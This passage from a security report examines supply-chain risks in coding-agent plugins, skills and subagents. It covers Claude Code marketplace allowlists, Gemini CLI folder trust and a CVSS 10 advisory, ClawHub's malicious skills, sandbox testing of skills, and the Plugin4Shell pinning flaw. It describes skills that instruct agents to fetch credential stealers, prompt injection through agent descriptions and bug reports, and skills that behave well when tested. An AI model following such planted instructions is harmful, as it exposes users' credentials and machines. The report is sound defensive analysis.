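The restrictions help most clearly when a plugin contains only agents. Nothing in such a plugin can run on its own, so any harm has to go through the model and the permission checks. Adding skills weakens this protection, because a skill can include shell commands that Claude Code runs directly, unless the organisation has turned that feature off. The permission mode is the only restricted power that a plugin author can't move to another part of the plugin, since the plugin's settings file has no effect on it. This limit gives little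 protection if the plugin also has a hostile hook, which can act without a permission check.

### Restricting where plugins come from

Since a plugin can act with the user's access, choosing whose plugins to allow matters more than limiting their agents. Claude Code installs plugins from registries called marketplaces. By default, users can add any marketplace, including a stranger's GitHub repository. Anthropic's installation guide describes a confirmation step when a user adds and installs from a new marketplace inside a session, but the equivalent shell command has none.

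An organisation can restrict where users get plugins with `strictKnownMarketplaces`, an allowlist of marketplace sources. Administrators deploy it through managed settings, which users can't override. If they don't set it, there is no restriction, and if they set an empty list, users can't install from any marketplace. Claude Code checks the list when someone adds a marketplace and again at every installation or update, according to Anthropic's settings reference. Users therefore can't install or update plugins from a marketplace they added before the policy existed, unless it is on the list. Plugins already installed from it presumably keep working, because the check applies only to fetching. GitHub (2026) adopted the same setting for Copilot's command-line tool and the VS Code editor in June, as a public preview.

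The allowlist approves whole marketplaces rather than individual plugins. A marketplace lists plugins and where to fetch them, so an approved one can point to code that someone else hosts. Its owner can also replace some of a plugin's hooks through the marketplace entry. Plugins can change after the marketplace is approved, and the pinning meant to prevent such changes has had a flaw. Anthropic's *Manage plugins for your organization* describes how organisations that want closer control can distribute a curated set. Anthropic also offers a scan that blocks uploaded skills and plugins if it finds malicious content in them.

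Administrators can accidentally make the allowlist ineffective. An organisation may deliver managed settings both from Anthropic's servers and from a file on each machine. According to Anthropic's guide for administrators, Claude Code by default uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy and ignores most of the others' contents. If the allowlist is in the file and the server delivers an unrelated policy, the allowlist apparently has no effect. Claude Code shows no warning, although its status command lists the sources it skipped. People can also load a plugin for one session from a folder instead of a marketplace, and administrators have to turn that off separately.

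Another managed setting, `strictPluginOnlyCustomization`, blocks agents, skills, hooks and MCP servers that come from users and projects. Combined with the allowlist, it restricts new agents to those from the organisation or from plugins in approved marketplaces. It also prevents users from restoring a plugin agent's missing powers by copying its file. However, engineers can no longer write a quick agent for their own use.

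### Names that look official

Claude Code puts a plugin's name in front of each of its components, so an agent called `reviewer` in a plugin called `deploy-tools` appears as `deploy-tools:reviewer`. This prevents accidental clashes and shows the user which plugin an agent came from. It doesn't identify who wrote the plugin, because authors choose the names. A marketplace can also list a plugin under a different name from the one in its own file, so the user turns the plugin on under one name and sees another in front of its agents.

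An author could choose a plugin name that looks like one of Anthropic's. Anthropic's validation command checks for such names, ignoring capitalization and differences in punctuation between words, and the commands for creating a plugin and tagging a release refuse them. This helps honest authors avoid confusing names, but a dishonest author can bypass the check by writing the file by hand, because Claude Code still installs and loads plugins with refused names. Anthropic doesn't explain why it allows them, though a hard block might break plugins that people already use.

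Marketplace names are better protected. Claude Code accepts Anthropic's official and community marketplace names only for repositories in Anthropic's own GitHub account, and it checks this on the user's side. In an installation command, the marketplace name after the @ sign is much better evidence of origin than the plugin name before it. The agent's label omits the marketplace name, so a user who sees an official-looking prefix has to look up the plugin to find its marketplace.

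## Gemini CLI: asking the user before trusting a project's agents

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, relies on the user's judgement where OpenClaw would refuse a child agent and Claude Code would remove some of the child's powers. It asks whether the user trusts a project's folder, then asks about any agent definition in it that the user hasn't already accepted. If the user says yes to both, a stranger's agent can have the same powers as one the user wrote.

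### Agents that arrive with the code

A project's agent definitions are text files in its `.gemini/agents` folder, and the user's own are in `~/.gemini/agents`. Google's *Subagents have arrived in Gemini CLI* suggests committing the project's definitions to the repository so that the whole team can use them. Anyone else who downloads the repository also gets them, even if they only want to read the code.

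According to Google's *Subagents*, an agent whose definition lists no tools inherits all of its parent's. A definition can also set up an MCP server for that agent alone, which Claude Code doesn't allow in plugin agents. Gemini CLI is stricter about nesting, because a child can't start children of its own even if its definition gives it every tool.

As in Claude Code, the parent chooses a child by its description, so it may give a user's task to a project's agent even if the user has never typed that agent's name. Google advises authors on how to word a description so that the parent uses the agent consistently.

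Another problem is that when users write a permission rule for a single agent, Gemini CLI matches it by the agent's name. Google's example lets an agent called `pr-creator` push code without asking. If a user with this rule downloads a project with a different `pr-creator`, that agent apparently gets the same permission. Tying the rule to a hash of the agent's definition would prevent this.

### Remote agents and Google credentials

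The same folder can hold definitions of remote agents, which Gemini CLI reaches through the A2A protocol. According to Google's *Remote Subagents*, a definition needs little more than a name and the address of an agent card, and one file can define several agents. A downloaded project can therefore connect the parent agent to a stranger's server, which receives whatever the parent writes in the task.

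Many remote agents require the caller to sign in. Gemini CLI can do this with the login that Google's developer tools share on a machine. With this option, it sends credentials only to hosts under `googleapis.com` and `run.app`, and rejects requests to any other host. An agent at a `googleapis.com` address gets an access token, which authorises calls to Google's services and by default covers Google Cloud as a whole. An agent at a `run.app` address gets an identity token, which proves who is calling and specifies the host it is meant for.

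Without this rule, a project's author could define a remote agent on a private server, collect an access token when the parent agent called it, and use the victim's Google Cloud account until the token expired. The rule is more dependable than asking the user because it works even if the user notices nothing.

The rule confirms that Google hosts the server, but not whose agent runs on it. The `run.app` domain belongs to Cloud Run, where Google's customers, who may include attackers, publish their own programs. The identity token limits the harm because any other service will reject it if that service checks the token's intended host.

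Until August 2026, the rule also let Gemini CLI send a token to an approved host over an unencrypted connection, so someone watching the network could have read it. Version 0.54.0 requires encryption, according to Google's *Gemini CLI release notes*.

Google's manual gives no equivalent host rule for API keys, passwords and other kinds of token. For API keys and passwords, a definition can name an environment variable that holds the secret or a shell command that prints it. Google recommends both over writing the secret into a file that other people can download, which is good advice for honest authors. But the author of the definition then chooses both the secret and the server that receives it, and only the user can check that the two belong together. A user who accepts a remote agent can also be allowing a shell command to run on their own machine.

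### Trusting a folder

Google's *Trusted Folders* describes the dialog in which the user decides whether to trust a project as a whole. When someone first runs Gemini CLI in a folder, it scans the folder and shows this dialog. The user can trust the folder, trust its parent folder and everything inside that, or refuse. Gemini CLI saves the answer and doesn't show the dialog again.

The dialog lists the project's custom commands, MCP servers, hooks, skills and any settings that would override the user's own. It also warns about dangerous settings, such as one that turns off the sandbox. Google's list of what the dialog shows doesn't include agent definitions, although they can do as much harm as a skill.

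If the user refuses, Gemini CLI runs in a restricted mode, which has these effects:

- It ignores the project's settings file and its environment variables.
- It doesn't connect to any MCP server or load any custom command, including the user's own commands.
- It doesn't automatically load context files from directories named in the project's settings.
- It asks before every tool call, even if the user has turned on automatic approval everywhere else.
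- The user can't install, update or remove extensions.

Google's manual also doesn't mention agent definitions in its description of restricted mode, so it is unclear whether a project's agents still load after the user declines to trust the project. Any that do load would have to ask before each tool call. Restricted mode may have had a gap, because version 0.59.0 added a filter for MCP servers to it in late August 2026.

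Google's documentation is inconsistent about whether this protection is on by default. *Trusted Folders* describes it as off until the user enables it, while *Gemini CLI configuration* lists it as on. The configuration page is probably right, because a marker in its text shows that software generates its list of settings, which makes the list less likely to be out of date. The January 2026 release notes also report a change that made folders untrusted by default. An administrator who depends on the feature should set it explicitly.

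Folder trust applies to a location, a weakness that matters more for agents than for most other files. If a user trusts a project and later downloads an update that adds agents, the folder is still trusted. Trusting a parent folder is riskier because it also covers projects the user hasn't downloaded yet. If Gemini CLI is connected to a code editor, the editor's trust setting overrides the saved one, so a decision someone made in order to edit files can also determine what an agent may load.

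### Accepting each agent

Acknowledgement, the question about individual agents, partly fills this gap. Gemini CLI keeps a hash of each project agent that the user has accepted. When it finds an agent in the project, it compares the agent's hash with its record and asks the user if there is no match. Changing an agent's definition changes its hash, so Gemini CLI asks again. The mechanism is in the program's source code, but Google's manual pages on subagents and trusted folders don't mention it.

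In one revision of the code, Gemini CLI registers every agent it finds and asks the user about an unaccepted one only when the parent agent tries to use it. The user then has a reason to look at the definition, because there is a task for the agent to do. Under this design, the parent's model presumably reads the agent's description before anyone has accepted the agent. The project's author writes that description, so it could contain a prompt injection.

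The hash covers only the agent's definition. Google's example of an agent with an MCP server starts the server from a separate script, which someone can rewrite without changing the agent's hash. Remote agents are harder still to check, because their instructions and model are on another company's computer. The table shows which changes make Gemini CLI ask the user again in a folder they already trust.

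| What changes after the user has said yes | New question about the folder? | New question about the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| An update adds an agent | No | Yes |
| An update rewrites an agent's instructions or tools | No | Yes |
| An update rewrites a script that the agent's MCP server runs | No | No |
| A remote agent's owner changes its model or instructions | No | No |

Automatic-approval mode, which Google calls YOLO mode, approves all tool calls without asking the user. A parent agent calls a child agent as a tool, and the acknowledgement code checks for this mode, presumably to skip the question. An agent that had just arrived in an update could then start work without anyone having accepted it. Gemini CLI turns its sandbox on by default in this mode, which limits the damage to files and programs, and an organisation can disable the mode.

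Users can turn off both local and remote child agents with a single setting. The setting didn't fully work at first. Releasebot's *Gemini CLI Updates & Release Notes*, an independent copy of Google's announcements, lists a fix in version 0.57.0 that stops child agents from running when the feature is disabled.

### The April 2026 advisory

Developers often run Gemini CLI unattended, for example in a GitHub job that starts whenever someone proposes a change to the code, so nobody is there to answer a dialog. Until April 2026, Gemini CLI automatically trusted the folder in these runs, even though strangers could supply its contents.

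Google disclosed the flaw on 24 April, and OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reproduces the advisory. An unattended run loaded configuration and environment variables from the project without checking that anyone had decided to trust it, so an outsider who had written those files could run commands of their choice on the machine. The advisory credits Elad Meged of Novee Security and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security with reporting the flaw. According to Novee's account, quoted in The Hacker News' *Google Fixes CVSS 10 Gemini CLI CI RCE* (2026), the commands ran on the host before the agent's sandbox had started, so a sandbox gave no protection.

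The advisory covers a second missing check. In automatic-approval mode, Gemini CLI ignored the detailed part of an operator's allowlist for shell commands, so permitting one harmless command in effect permitted all of them. A prompt injection in a bug report could exploit this.

The flaw has a severity score of 10.0, the maximum, because an attacker needed no account on the system and no action by a user. It affected only unattended runs of Gemini CLI, not interactive sessions. It had no CVE number in early reports, but Corgea's *Gemini CLI* now lists it as CVE-2026-12537.

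| Software | Affected | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, stable | All versions before 0.39.1 | 0.39.1 |
| Gemini CLI, preview | 0.40.0-preview.2 | 0.40.0-preview.3 |
| Google's GitHub Action for running it | All versions before 0.1.22 | 0.1.22 |

Google's GitHub Action downloads the newest Gemini CLI unless the operator has pinned it to a specific version, so many jobs received the fix automatically. Operators who had pinned a version had to upgrade by hand. Pinning protects against a bad update, but it also keeps a known flaw in place until someone changes the pinned version.

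The fix broke some existing jobs, as Google had warned it would. A job that relied on automatic trust no longer loads the project's settings. According to Google's manual, Gemini CLI fails closed, stopping with an error, if it runs in an untrusted folder with folder trust enabled. The operator can at least learn from the error what to look at. Failures caused by the stricter allowlist can be harder to diagnose, because a job may fail silently when a command it used to run is no longer permitted.

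To get a job working again, the operator sets a variable that declares the folder trusted. Google advises doing this directly if the contents come from trusted collaborators, and hardening the job first if they don't. With the fix, the operator has to trust the folder deliberately, but makes that decision once, before anyone has seen the contents. Because the variable is set in both cases, a job that handles strangers' code relies on the hardening for its safety, such as a short list of permitted commands and few credentials.

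Google's developers have since had to fix how Gemini CLI handles folder trust several times. In July 2026 they began enforcing it in the server that lets other programs use Gemini CLI through A2A, where the missing check could also have let an outsider run commands. Version 0.59.0 made the check fail closed, and version 0.64.0, in October, corrected how unattended runs pass the trust decision to the rest of the program. OpenClaw's developers had the same difficulty with their sandbox rule.

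### What a person can judge

Suppose the software company keeps its code reviewer in `.gemini/agents`, and a contractor proposes a change that includes adding a sentence to the reviewer's instructions. The sentence is a plausible claim that another team has already checked the payments folder. When an engineer downloads the contractor's branch into a trusted folder, Gemini CLI doesn't ask whether to trust the folder. It does ask about the reviewer, because the reviewer's hash has changed, and the engineer has to decide whether the claim is true.

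Asking the user helps here because the engineer knows that the contractor had no reason to touch the reviewer, which a program could not easily know. People can readily notice when an agent appears unexpectedly or a project comes from someone unfamiliar. A flat refusal would also stop colleagues from sharing useful agents, and Google put definitions in the repository to allow that sharing.

But the engineer may not read the file, because the question appears while they are trying to get work done. Refusing is immediately inconvenient, particularly for a folder, where Gemini CLI then asks for approval before every tool call, while accepting has no visible downside. Even a careful reader may miss a threat, because a hostile instruction can look just like ordinary review advice, and the script or remote server behind an agent may not be in the file at all. Gemini CLI could make the judgement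 easier by showing which lines had changed since the last approval, and which tools and servers the agent would get.

Approval protects users least when it is the only safeguard, because a user who wrongly approves an agent grants it everything specified in its definition. In Claude Code, a user who misjudges a plugin that contains only agents is still protected by the limits on hooks, servers and permission modes. Gemini CLI users can write rules that restrict a particular agent, but only if they know about it.

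When the company runs the same reviewer unattended on each proposed change, the engineer isn't there to be asked, so their knowledge doesn't help. The folder contains the contractor's version of the code, including the reviewer's definition. If the operator has declared the folder trusted, the contractor may be able to edit the instructions of the agent that reviews their change. A safer job would load the reviewer's definition from the company's main branch and treat the proposed change only as material to read, so it wouldn't depend on someone being there to approve the agent.

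### The move to Antigravity

Google has replaced Gemini CLI with Antigravity CLI for most individual users. *An important update* (Lyalin and Mullen, 2026) announced on 19 May that Google was focusing on Antigravity, the development platform that includes the new terminal program, and that Gemini CLI would stop serving free users and subscribers to Google's consumer AI plans on 18 June. Organisations with a Standard or Enterprise licence for Gemini Code Assist keep access, as do people who pay for API keys. Google was still releasing new versions of Gemini CLI in mid-October, so the trust rules remain in use, mostly in companies.

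Antigravity CLI keeps child agents, skills and hooks, and turns extensions into plugins. Lyalin and Mullen cautioned that it wouldn't match every Gemini CLI feature at first, and they didn't mention folder trust or acknowledgement. Someone moving a project to Antigravity CLI should therefore check how it handles the project's agents before opening a stranger's code.

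## ClawHub: malicious skills in an open registry

OpenClaw's spawn checks don't cover a child agent's skills, which can come from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry. A security company that reviewed every skill on ClawHub reported that about 12% were malicious in early February 2026.

### How a skill reaches a child agent

When someone installs a skill from ClawHub, OpenClaw downloads it, unpacks it into a skills folder, and records its version and origin. The skill has no effect until an agent uses it. According to OpenClaw's *Skills*, the model can select a skill for a task, or a user can name one in a message. Either way, the model reads the skill's instruction file into the agent's context, alongside the operator's instructions.

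An ordinary installation puts the skill in one agent's workspace. Native children normally run as the same agent as their parent, so they should find the same skills there. If the operator installs a skill for all agents, it goes into a shared folder, and by default every native child can load it, regardless of which agent the child runs as. Sandboxing doesn't keep the skill out, because OpenClaw copies the agent's skills into the sandbox.

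Operators can give each agent an allowlist of skills, but there isn't one by default. The software company could use an allowlist to limit its code reviewer to a single security review skill, and the reviewer then wouldn't get any skill that an engineer later installed for all agents. OpenClaw warns that the list doesn't restrict what an agent can do through the command line, so an agent that can run commands could presumably open the files of an excluded skill itself.

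A skill is not an agent, because it has no model or credentials and can't act until an agent reads it. But it can determine what an agent does, because the model carries out the skill's instructions with the agent's own tools and credentials. OpenClaw has a separate kind of package, called a claw, that defines a whole agent, including its tools and the exact version of each extension. The distinction between skills and agents is less clear in Docker's agent framework, where an operator can set a skill to run in its own sub-agent. Using the skill then creates a child agent that follows the skill's instructions.

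### The ClawHavoc campaign

As OpenClaw became popular, attackers registered as ClawHub developers and uploaded malicious skills in bulk, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy. OpenSourceMalware reports that the uploads came in two waves, a small one of 28 skills on 27–29 January 2026 and another from 31 January to 2 February.

Koi (2026) named the campaign. Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi, audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub with help from an OpenClaw agent and checked every finding. They found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which used nearly identical tactics.

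The 335 skills posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers and YouTube summarisers, and some had names that looked like misspellings of "ClawHub". Their documentation looked professional but told the reader to install another program first. On a Mac, that program was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month and which collects passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The Hacker News links all 335 skills to Atomic Stealer, but Koi's report shows that the Windows instructions led to a different program, which records keystrokes.

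ClawHub didn't check whether the prerequisite was what the skill claimed. The harmful program was stored elsewhere, so scanning only the skill's own files for known malware could have missed it. Koi describes users following the instructions, but an agent can follow them too. It is arguably worse when a child agent does so in the background, because no person sees the odd request.

Of the other six skills, two did the market searches they advertised but opened a backdoor during normal use, and three relied on a fake login tool. The last posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's configuration file, including its credentials, to an outsider.

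### Why the counts differ

Koi audited every skill in the registry at one point in time and found 341 malicious ones, so its count gives a rate as well as a total. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills, but the registry had grown past 10,700, so the malicious share had fallen below 8%.

SlowMist, a blockchain security company, built on Koi's list. It reviewed more than 400 suspect skills and eventually counted up to 472 malicious ones, according to Crypto News Navigator. Because SlowMist started from suspects and counted later, its total can't be used to estimate what share of the registry was malicious. OpenSourceMalware independently counted 386 malicious skills.

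VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*, which draws on Antiy's research, reports a much larger figure of 1,184. This figure covers packages that researchers had traced to 12 accounts by 5 February, and it may include repeated uploads or packages that ClawHub had already removed.

Koi's count is the easiest to check because the company published the name of every skill, but its category totals for the 335 skills add up to 345. Koi sells protection against this kind of attack, which is a reason to check its count, though nothing suggests that it inflated the total.

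### What a week-old account proved

The only restriction on publishing at the time was that the publisher's GitHub account had to be at least a week old. The rule didn't establish who the publisher was or whether the skill was safe, and an attacker could satisfy it by waiting a week.

The rule also didn't limit how much one account could publish, and 677 of the 1,184 packages came from a single account. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a malicious skill that returned under a new name after its removal and got nearly 100 installations.

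OpenClaw defended the rule in its documentation as a way to slow abuse without blocking legitimate contributors, which is a reasonable aim for a registry that depends on volunteers. But the registry also needed some check of the skills themselves, because even a stricter identity check wouldn't have shown that a skill was harmless.

ClawHub is still open to anyone. OpenClaw's *ClawHub*, from November 2026, requires a GitHub account "old enough" to publish but doesn't specify a minimum age. A user's guide on ClawHub quotes an error message that gives the minimum as 14 days, which is weak evidence that OpenClaw has raised it.

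OpenClaw has added controls based on what publishers do. Soon after the attack, ClawHub began letting users report skills and hiding any skill that more than three people had reported. It now also checks daily for signs of abuse by publishers and can automatically warn and then ban them, according to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*. Its rules prohibit disguised installation commands and bulk publishing of low-effort listings. For plugins, ClawHub checks that the publisher controls the organisation name in front of the package name.

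### Scanning skills before people install them

In February, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, would scan every skill on ClawHub. A language model also examined each skill for suspicious behaviour. ClawHub approved skills judged benign, put a warning on suspicious ones, and blocked downloads of malicious ones. OpenClaw cautioned that the scanning was "not a silver bullet", because a skill can contain harmful instructions to an agent in ordinary language that no virus signature matches.

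Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked between February and May. One had received a "Pass" even though it used the same kind of false prerequisite as ClawHavoc. Another apparently got through because scanners had skipped one of its files. A registry that fails closed would refuse any skill it couldn't read in full. OpenClaw deleted the five skills and banned their publishers, but nobody knows how many others had passed.

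In June, OpenClaw described a new system that combines its own static analysis (a search of the files for dangerous patterns) with VirusTotal and SkillSpector, a scanner from NVIDIA. An AI reviewer called ClawScan weighs their findings along with the skill's origin and moderation history, then gives a verdict. OpenClaw also published results for 67,453 skill versions, which show that the scanners rarely flagged the same ones. All three flagged only 468 versions in common. For any two scanners, at most 10.4% of the versions that either flagged were flagged by both.

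OpenClaw says the scanners disagree because each checks for a different kind of risk. This is plausible, since VirusTotal flagged 73% of the 206 versions that ClawScan classified as malicious, while SkillSpector flagged only 7%. But ClawScan receives VirusTotal's result before it classifies a version, so the 73% isn't independent evidence that VirusTotal was right. ClawScan also classified 25,504 versions as suspicious, more than a third of the total, so that warning doesn't help users much in choosing between skills.

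By November, ClawHub was holding back each release until the checks had passed. A release stays unpublished if the checks fail repeatedly or time out, according to OpenClaw's *Publishing*. ClawHub also rejects skills that contain compiled Python files, because one of its scanners can't inspect them, according to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*. Both rules make ClawHub fail closed and would be worth copying in other registries.

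A clean scan shows only that certain checks found nothing in one version of a skill, and OpenClaw still tells users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code. Operators can have OpenClaw run their own check before each installation or update. This check also covers skills from Git repositories, which ClawHub may never have scanned.

### Running a skill to see what it does

*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, found that existing scanners are unreliable when attackers disguise malicious skills. Its proposed system, SkillDetonate, has an ordinary agent use each skill in a sandbox while a monitor records the files, programs and network addresses involved. The system judges the skill by those records, not by the agent's opinion of it.

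SkillDetonate applies two rules. Sensitive data must not go to a network address outside an allowlist, and the skill must not write outside permitted folders or install or run programs from untrusted sources.

To apply the rule on sensitive data without risking real secrets, the sandbox returns a unique marker instead of the file's contents whenever something tries to read a file such as a stored key. If a program reads the marker, the monitor treats everything that program writes afterwards as marked, so it can follow the data even through encryption. Because each marker is unique, the monitor can identify which file it came from if it appears in something the agent writes.

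Some skills create further instructions while they run. SkillDetonate passes these to the agent in the same session so the monitor can observe their effects. Without this feature, average detection on synthetic attacks fell from 97% to 75%. Turning off the markers hardly affected detection but raised false alarms from 2% to 16%, because harmless skills also read sensitive files and use the network.

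The 97% is an average over original and disguised versions of the synthetic attacks. SkillDetonate detected 87% of real malicious skills, again including disguised versions. The researchers excluded 81 of the 703 real skills they started with because they couldn't reproduce the harmful behaviour in a Linux sandbox. Counting those 81 as misses would lower the rate to about 77%, though the researchers argue that the exclusion makes 87% a lower bound. They also left social engineering (tricking a person) out of the synthetic test, although ClawHavoc relied on it when users followed the instructions themselves.

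The 2% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from only three alarms in 150 tests of harmless skills. If that rate held for the 67,453 versions in OpenClaw's data, and only the 206 that ClawScan judged malicious really were, SkillDetonate would catch about 180 of them and raise about 1,350 false alarms. Nearly nine in ten alarms would be wrong, but a person would have far fewer skills to review than the 25,504 that ClawScan called suspicious.

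Scanning is still useful alongside trial runs. A Cisco scanner detected 99% of the real samples in their original form, compared with 88% for SkillDetonate, and took 21 seconds per skill instead of 153. Ji and colleagues recommend scanning as a fast first filter, followed by a trial run to catch disguised malicious behavior.

SkillDetonate missed most of the real skills that it failed to catch because the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't follow it. A cautious model is therefore a poor choice for the test, since another operator's agent may follow the instructions it ignores. The researchers suggest training a test agent to follow every instruction. Other missed attacks did nothing because they needed a server or an account that the sandbox didn't provide. An attacker can also write a skill that behaves well whenever it detects a test, and no trial run can rule this out completely.

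Permiso Security already sells a service called SandyClaw that test-runs skills in a sandbox and records their behaviour, according to *Trust Me, Import This* (2026).

SkillDetonate's two rules cover stolen data, forbidden changes to files and untrusted programs, but a skill can do harm without any of these. One of the five skills that Unit 42 found posed as a financial adviser and steered users to products through links that earned its author a commission. SkillDetonate would probably pass such a skill, as well as a security review skill with instructions for the company's code reviewer to overlook a flaw, because the only visible result of the second would be a favourable review.

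## Skills and plugins that changed after they were approved

A scan or trial run tests a skill as it exists on one day. Agents may keep loading the skill for months, while its files or the web pages it refers to may change. Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use. The gap matters a great deal for child agents, because an operator may approve a plugin once and a parent agent may then spawn the plugin's agents many times a day.

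On 5 July 2026, skills.sh, a public skill registry owned by the web company Vercel, recorded its first installs of a family of skills copied from Paperclip, a popular AI tool. The copies were identical to the originals, so a reviewer who read them that day would have found nothing wrong. On 11 July, the publisher added a document with instructions for agents to download and run a program that stole credentials. The skills kept their names, listings and existing installs.

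### Three weeks on skills.sh

These dates come from *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, a report by Zenity Labs, the research team of a company that sells security for agents. The attacker had put malicious code elsewhere in the same repository on 6 July. A reviewer could have had five days' warning, but only by reading the whole repository, not just the skills.

Even after 11 July, the main file of each skill described only legitimate tasks. The harmful instruction was in a separate setup guide, which agents were to open only if they needed to install or start Paperclip. Honest authors also split skills this way to save space in the context window. Some of the skills sent the agent to another skill that contained the guide, so a scanner that judged each skill alone could have approved them.

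By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the family. Vercel counts installs rather than users, and Zenity Labs added up the counters of several related skills, so one person could be counted many times. An install also doesn't show that an agent ever opened the setup guide. Zenity Labs says it doesn't know how many victims there were.

On the day the skills turned malicious, the registry's trending list showed 46,600 installs across six of them, so most of the 1.7 million installs probably came later. A fresh check at installation could have protected many of those later users. The clean period still helped the attacker, because the skills became popular then, and later users could mistake that popularity for a safety record.

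The same attacker also uploaded two infected packages to PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. Outside researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The skills stayed up for 22 days. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs. One likely reason for the difference is that the packages contained the stealing program itself, while the skills, like those in ClawHavoc, contained only an instruction to fetch it.

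Removing a skill from a registry doesn't remove it from computers where it is already installed, as TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* points out. Zenity's researchers also found hundreds of empty packages, which pass any check, under names that someone had apparently reserved for later attacks.

Zenity (2026) announced its findings alongside AI Total, a free service that runs skills in a contained environment, so it had a reason to make the threat look large. However, archived copies of the registry support its claim that the skills were trending in July.

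### A harmless file with a changeable link

AIR, a security company also known as Air Security, showed in June 2026 that an attacker doesn't need to change the skill. It published a skill called `brand-landingpage`, which offered to design a web page with Google's Stitch tool. The skill told agents to install Stitch's software by following the documentation at a link. AIR owned the linked site, which at first led to the real documentation.

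Every scanner AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, marked the skill safe, according to The Hacker News (2026). After people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page to tell agents to run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address.

Hoppe's *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (2026) found no malicious line in the file. The skill told the agent to treat the documentation as authoritative, install whatever was missing and not bother the user with the details. Hoppe notes that an honest author might write the same instructions for a new tool. Only the address was wrong, and to notice that, a reviewer would have had to know that Google hosts Stitch somewhere else.

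AIR also made the skill look more trustworthy by getting it accepted into a marketplace repository with about 36,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. It then advertised the skill on Instagram. AIR says the skill reached roughly 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody outside the company has confirmed that number, and AIR was launching its own skill marketplace at the time. The method is better supported, because the skill was still public when Hoppe read it in September, and Trail of Bits, another security company, had got past several of the same scanners three weeks before AIR published.

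A link can become dangerous even if the skill's author is honest. *Partnering with Air*, an announcement by AIR investor Sequoia Capital, describes a later project in which AIR found 925 skills that relied on dead links. AIR registered the abandoned addresses and, by its own count, gained control of about 134,000 agents that had installed those skills. Checking who owned each address when the skill was reviewed would not have prevented this.

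### How pinning is supposed to work

Pinning is the usual way to stop an approved component from changing. Most coding-agent plugins are kept in Git, the system that developers use to store successive versions of their code. For these plugins, pinning should work as follows:

1. A reviewer reads one snapshot of the plugin's files, which Git calls a commit.
2. Git computes a 40-character hash that covers every file in the snapshot.
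3. The marketplace records the hash in its catalogue, next to the address of the plugin's repository.
4. When someone installs the plugin, the harness asks Git for the commit with that hash.
5. The harness finds out which commit Git has actually put on the disk, compares its hash with the one in the catalogue, and stops if they differ.
6. At every update, the harness makes the request and the comparison again before it runs anything from the plugin.

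The comparison has to happen on the user's machine. A marketplace can publish the right hash, but it can't see which files arrive.

### Plugin4Shell: a pin that nobody compared

On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed a flaw, which it named Plugin4Shell, in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Each harness requested the pinned commit but didn't check that the commit it received was the same one. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains that Git can sometimes resolve such a request to something else in the repository. Someone who controlled the repository could use this to deliver unreviewed code, and the harness would still report a clean installation at the pinned commit. The new code could include hooks, so Claude Code's limits on plugin agents wouldn't have contained it.

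People who had already installed a plugin were exposed too. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026). When a marketplace approved a routine update and changed the pin, the harness fetched the plugin again without comparing anything. The user didn't have to click anything or make a mistake.

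The attack worked only if the attacker controlled the plugin's repository, either as its author or by taking it over. For Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, the repository also had to be on a host that allows names resembling hashes, such as Bitbucket or a self-hosted server. GitHub doesn't allow them, which presumably protected a large share of plugins. Gemini CLI's version of the flaw didn't involve such names, so GitHub's rule probably didn't protect its users. AIR had working demonstrations against all four agents, but Help Net Security doesn't mention any real attacks.

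AIR found the flaw in May and told the vendors in June. *Plugin4Shell* (Digital Matters, 2026) checked the vendors' public pages on 27 September, and the table combines the results with AIR's account.

| Agent | Fixed version | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR on 17 June but didn't mention it in the release notes |
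| Codex | 0.146.0 | OpenAI listed the new check in its changelog, and AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | None found by 27 September | GitHub said its platform blocks names that imitate hashes |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google said on 4 August that it would not patch a deprecated product |

GitHub's answer covers only plugins hosted on GitHub. AIR's researchers replied that Copilot also accepts repositories from other hosts, according to ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. GitHub's manual describes a pinned plugin as unaffected by later changes in its repository, but Copilot can't guarantee this without the comparison.

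Google's answer is harder to defend, because organisations with a licence can still use Gemini CLI. Google recommends moving to Antigravity, which AIR's researchers say lacks this kind of pinning. If so, Antigravity can't wrongly report that a plugin is pinned, but it also can't keep a plugin at the version somebody reviewed.

AIR sells protection here too. It says customers of its own marketplace and filter were not affected, but also that no marketplace alone can guarantee a pin. The vendors' fixes are better evidence that the flaw was real, particularly OpenAI's, because OpenAI named the missing check in its changelog.

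### What a correct pin leaves out

A harness that compares hashes can verify only the files in the commit. If one of those files contains a link, the hash covers the link's text but not the page it leads to. AIR's June skill would have passed a hash check both before and after the page changed. This is why Anthropic's documentation warns about skills that fetch outside pages.

Red Hat makes the same point about MCP servers. A plugin can specify a fixed address for a server, but the server's owner can change what it returns without a commit or a review. Red Hat also warns against references to a branch, such as `main`, because a branch name always refers to the latest version. The table lists what a commit hash covers for each part of a plugin, assuming the harness checks the hash.

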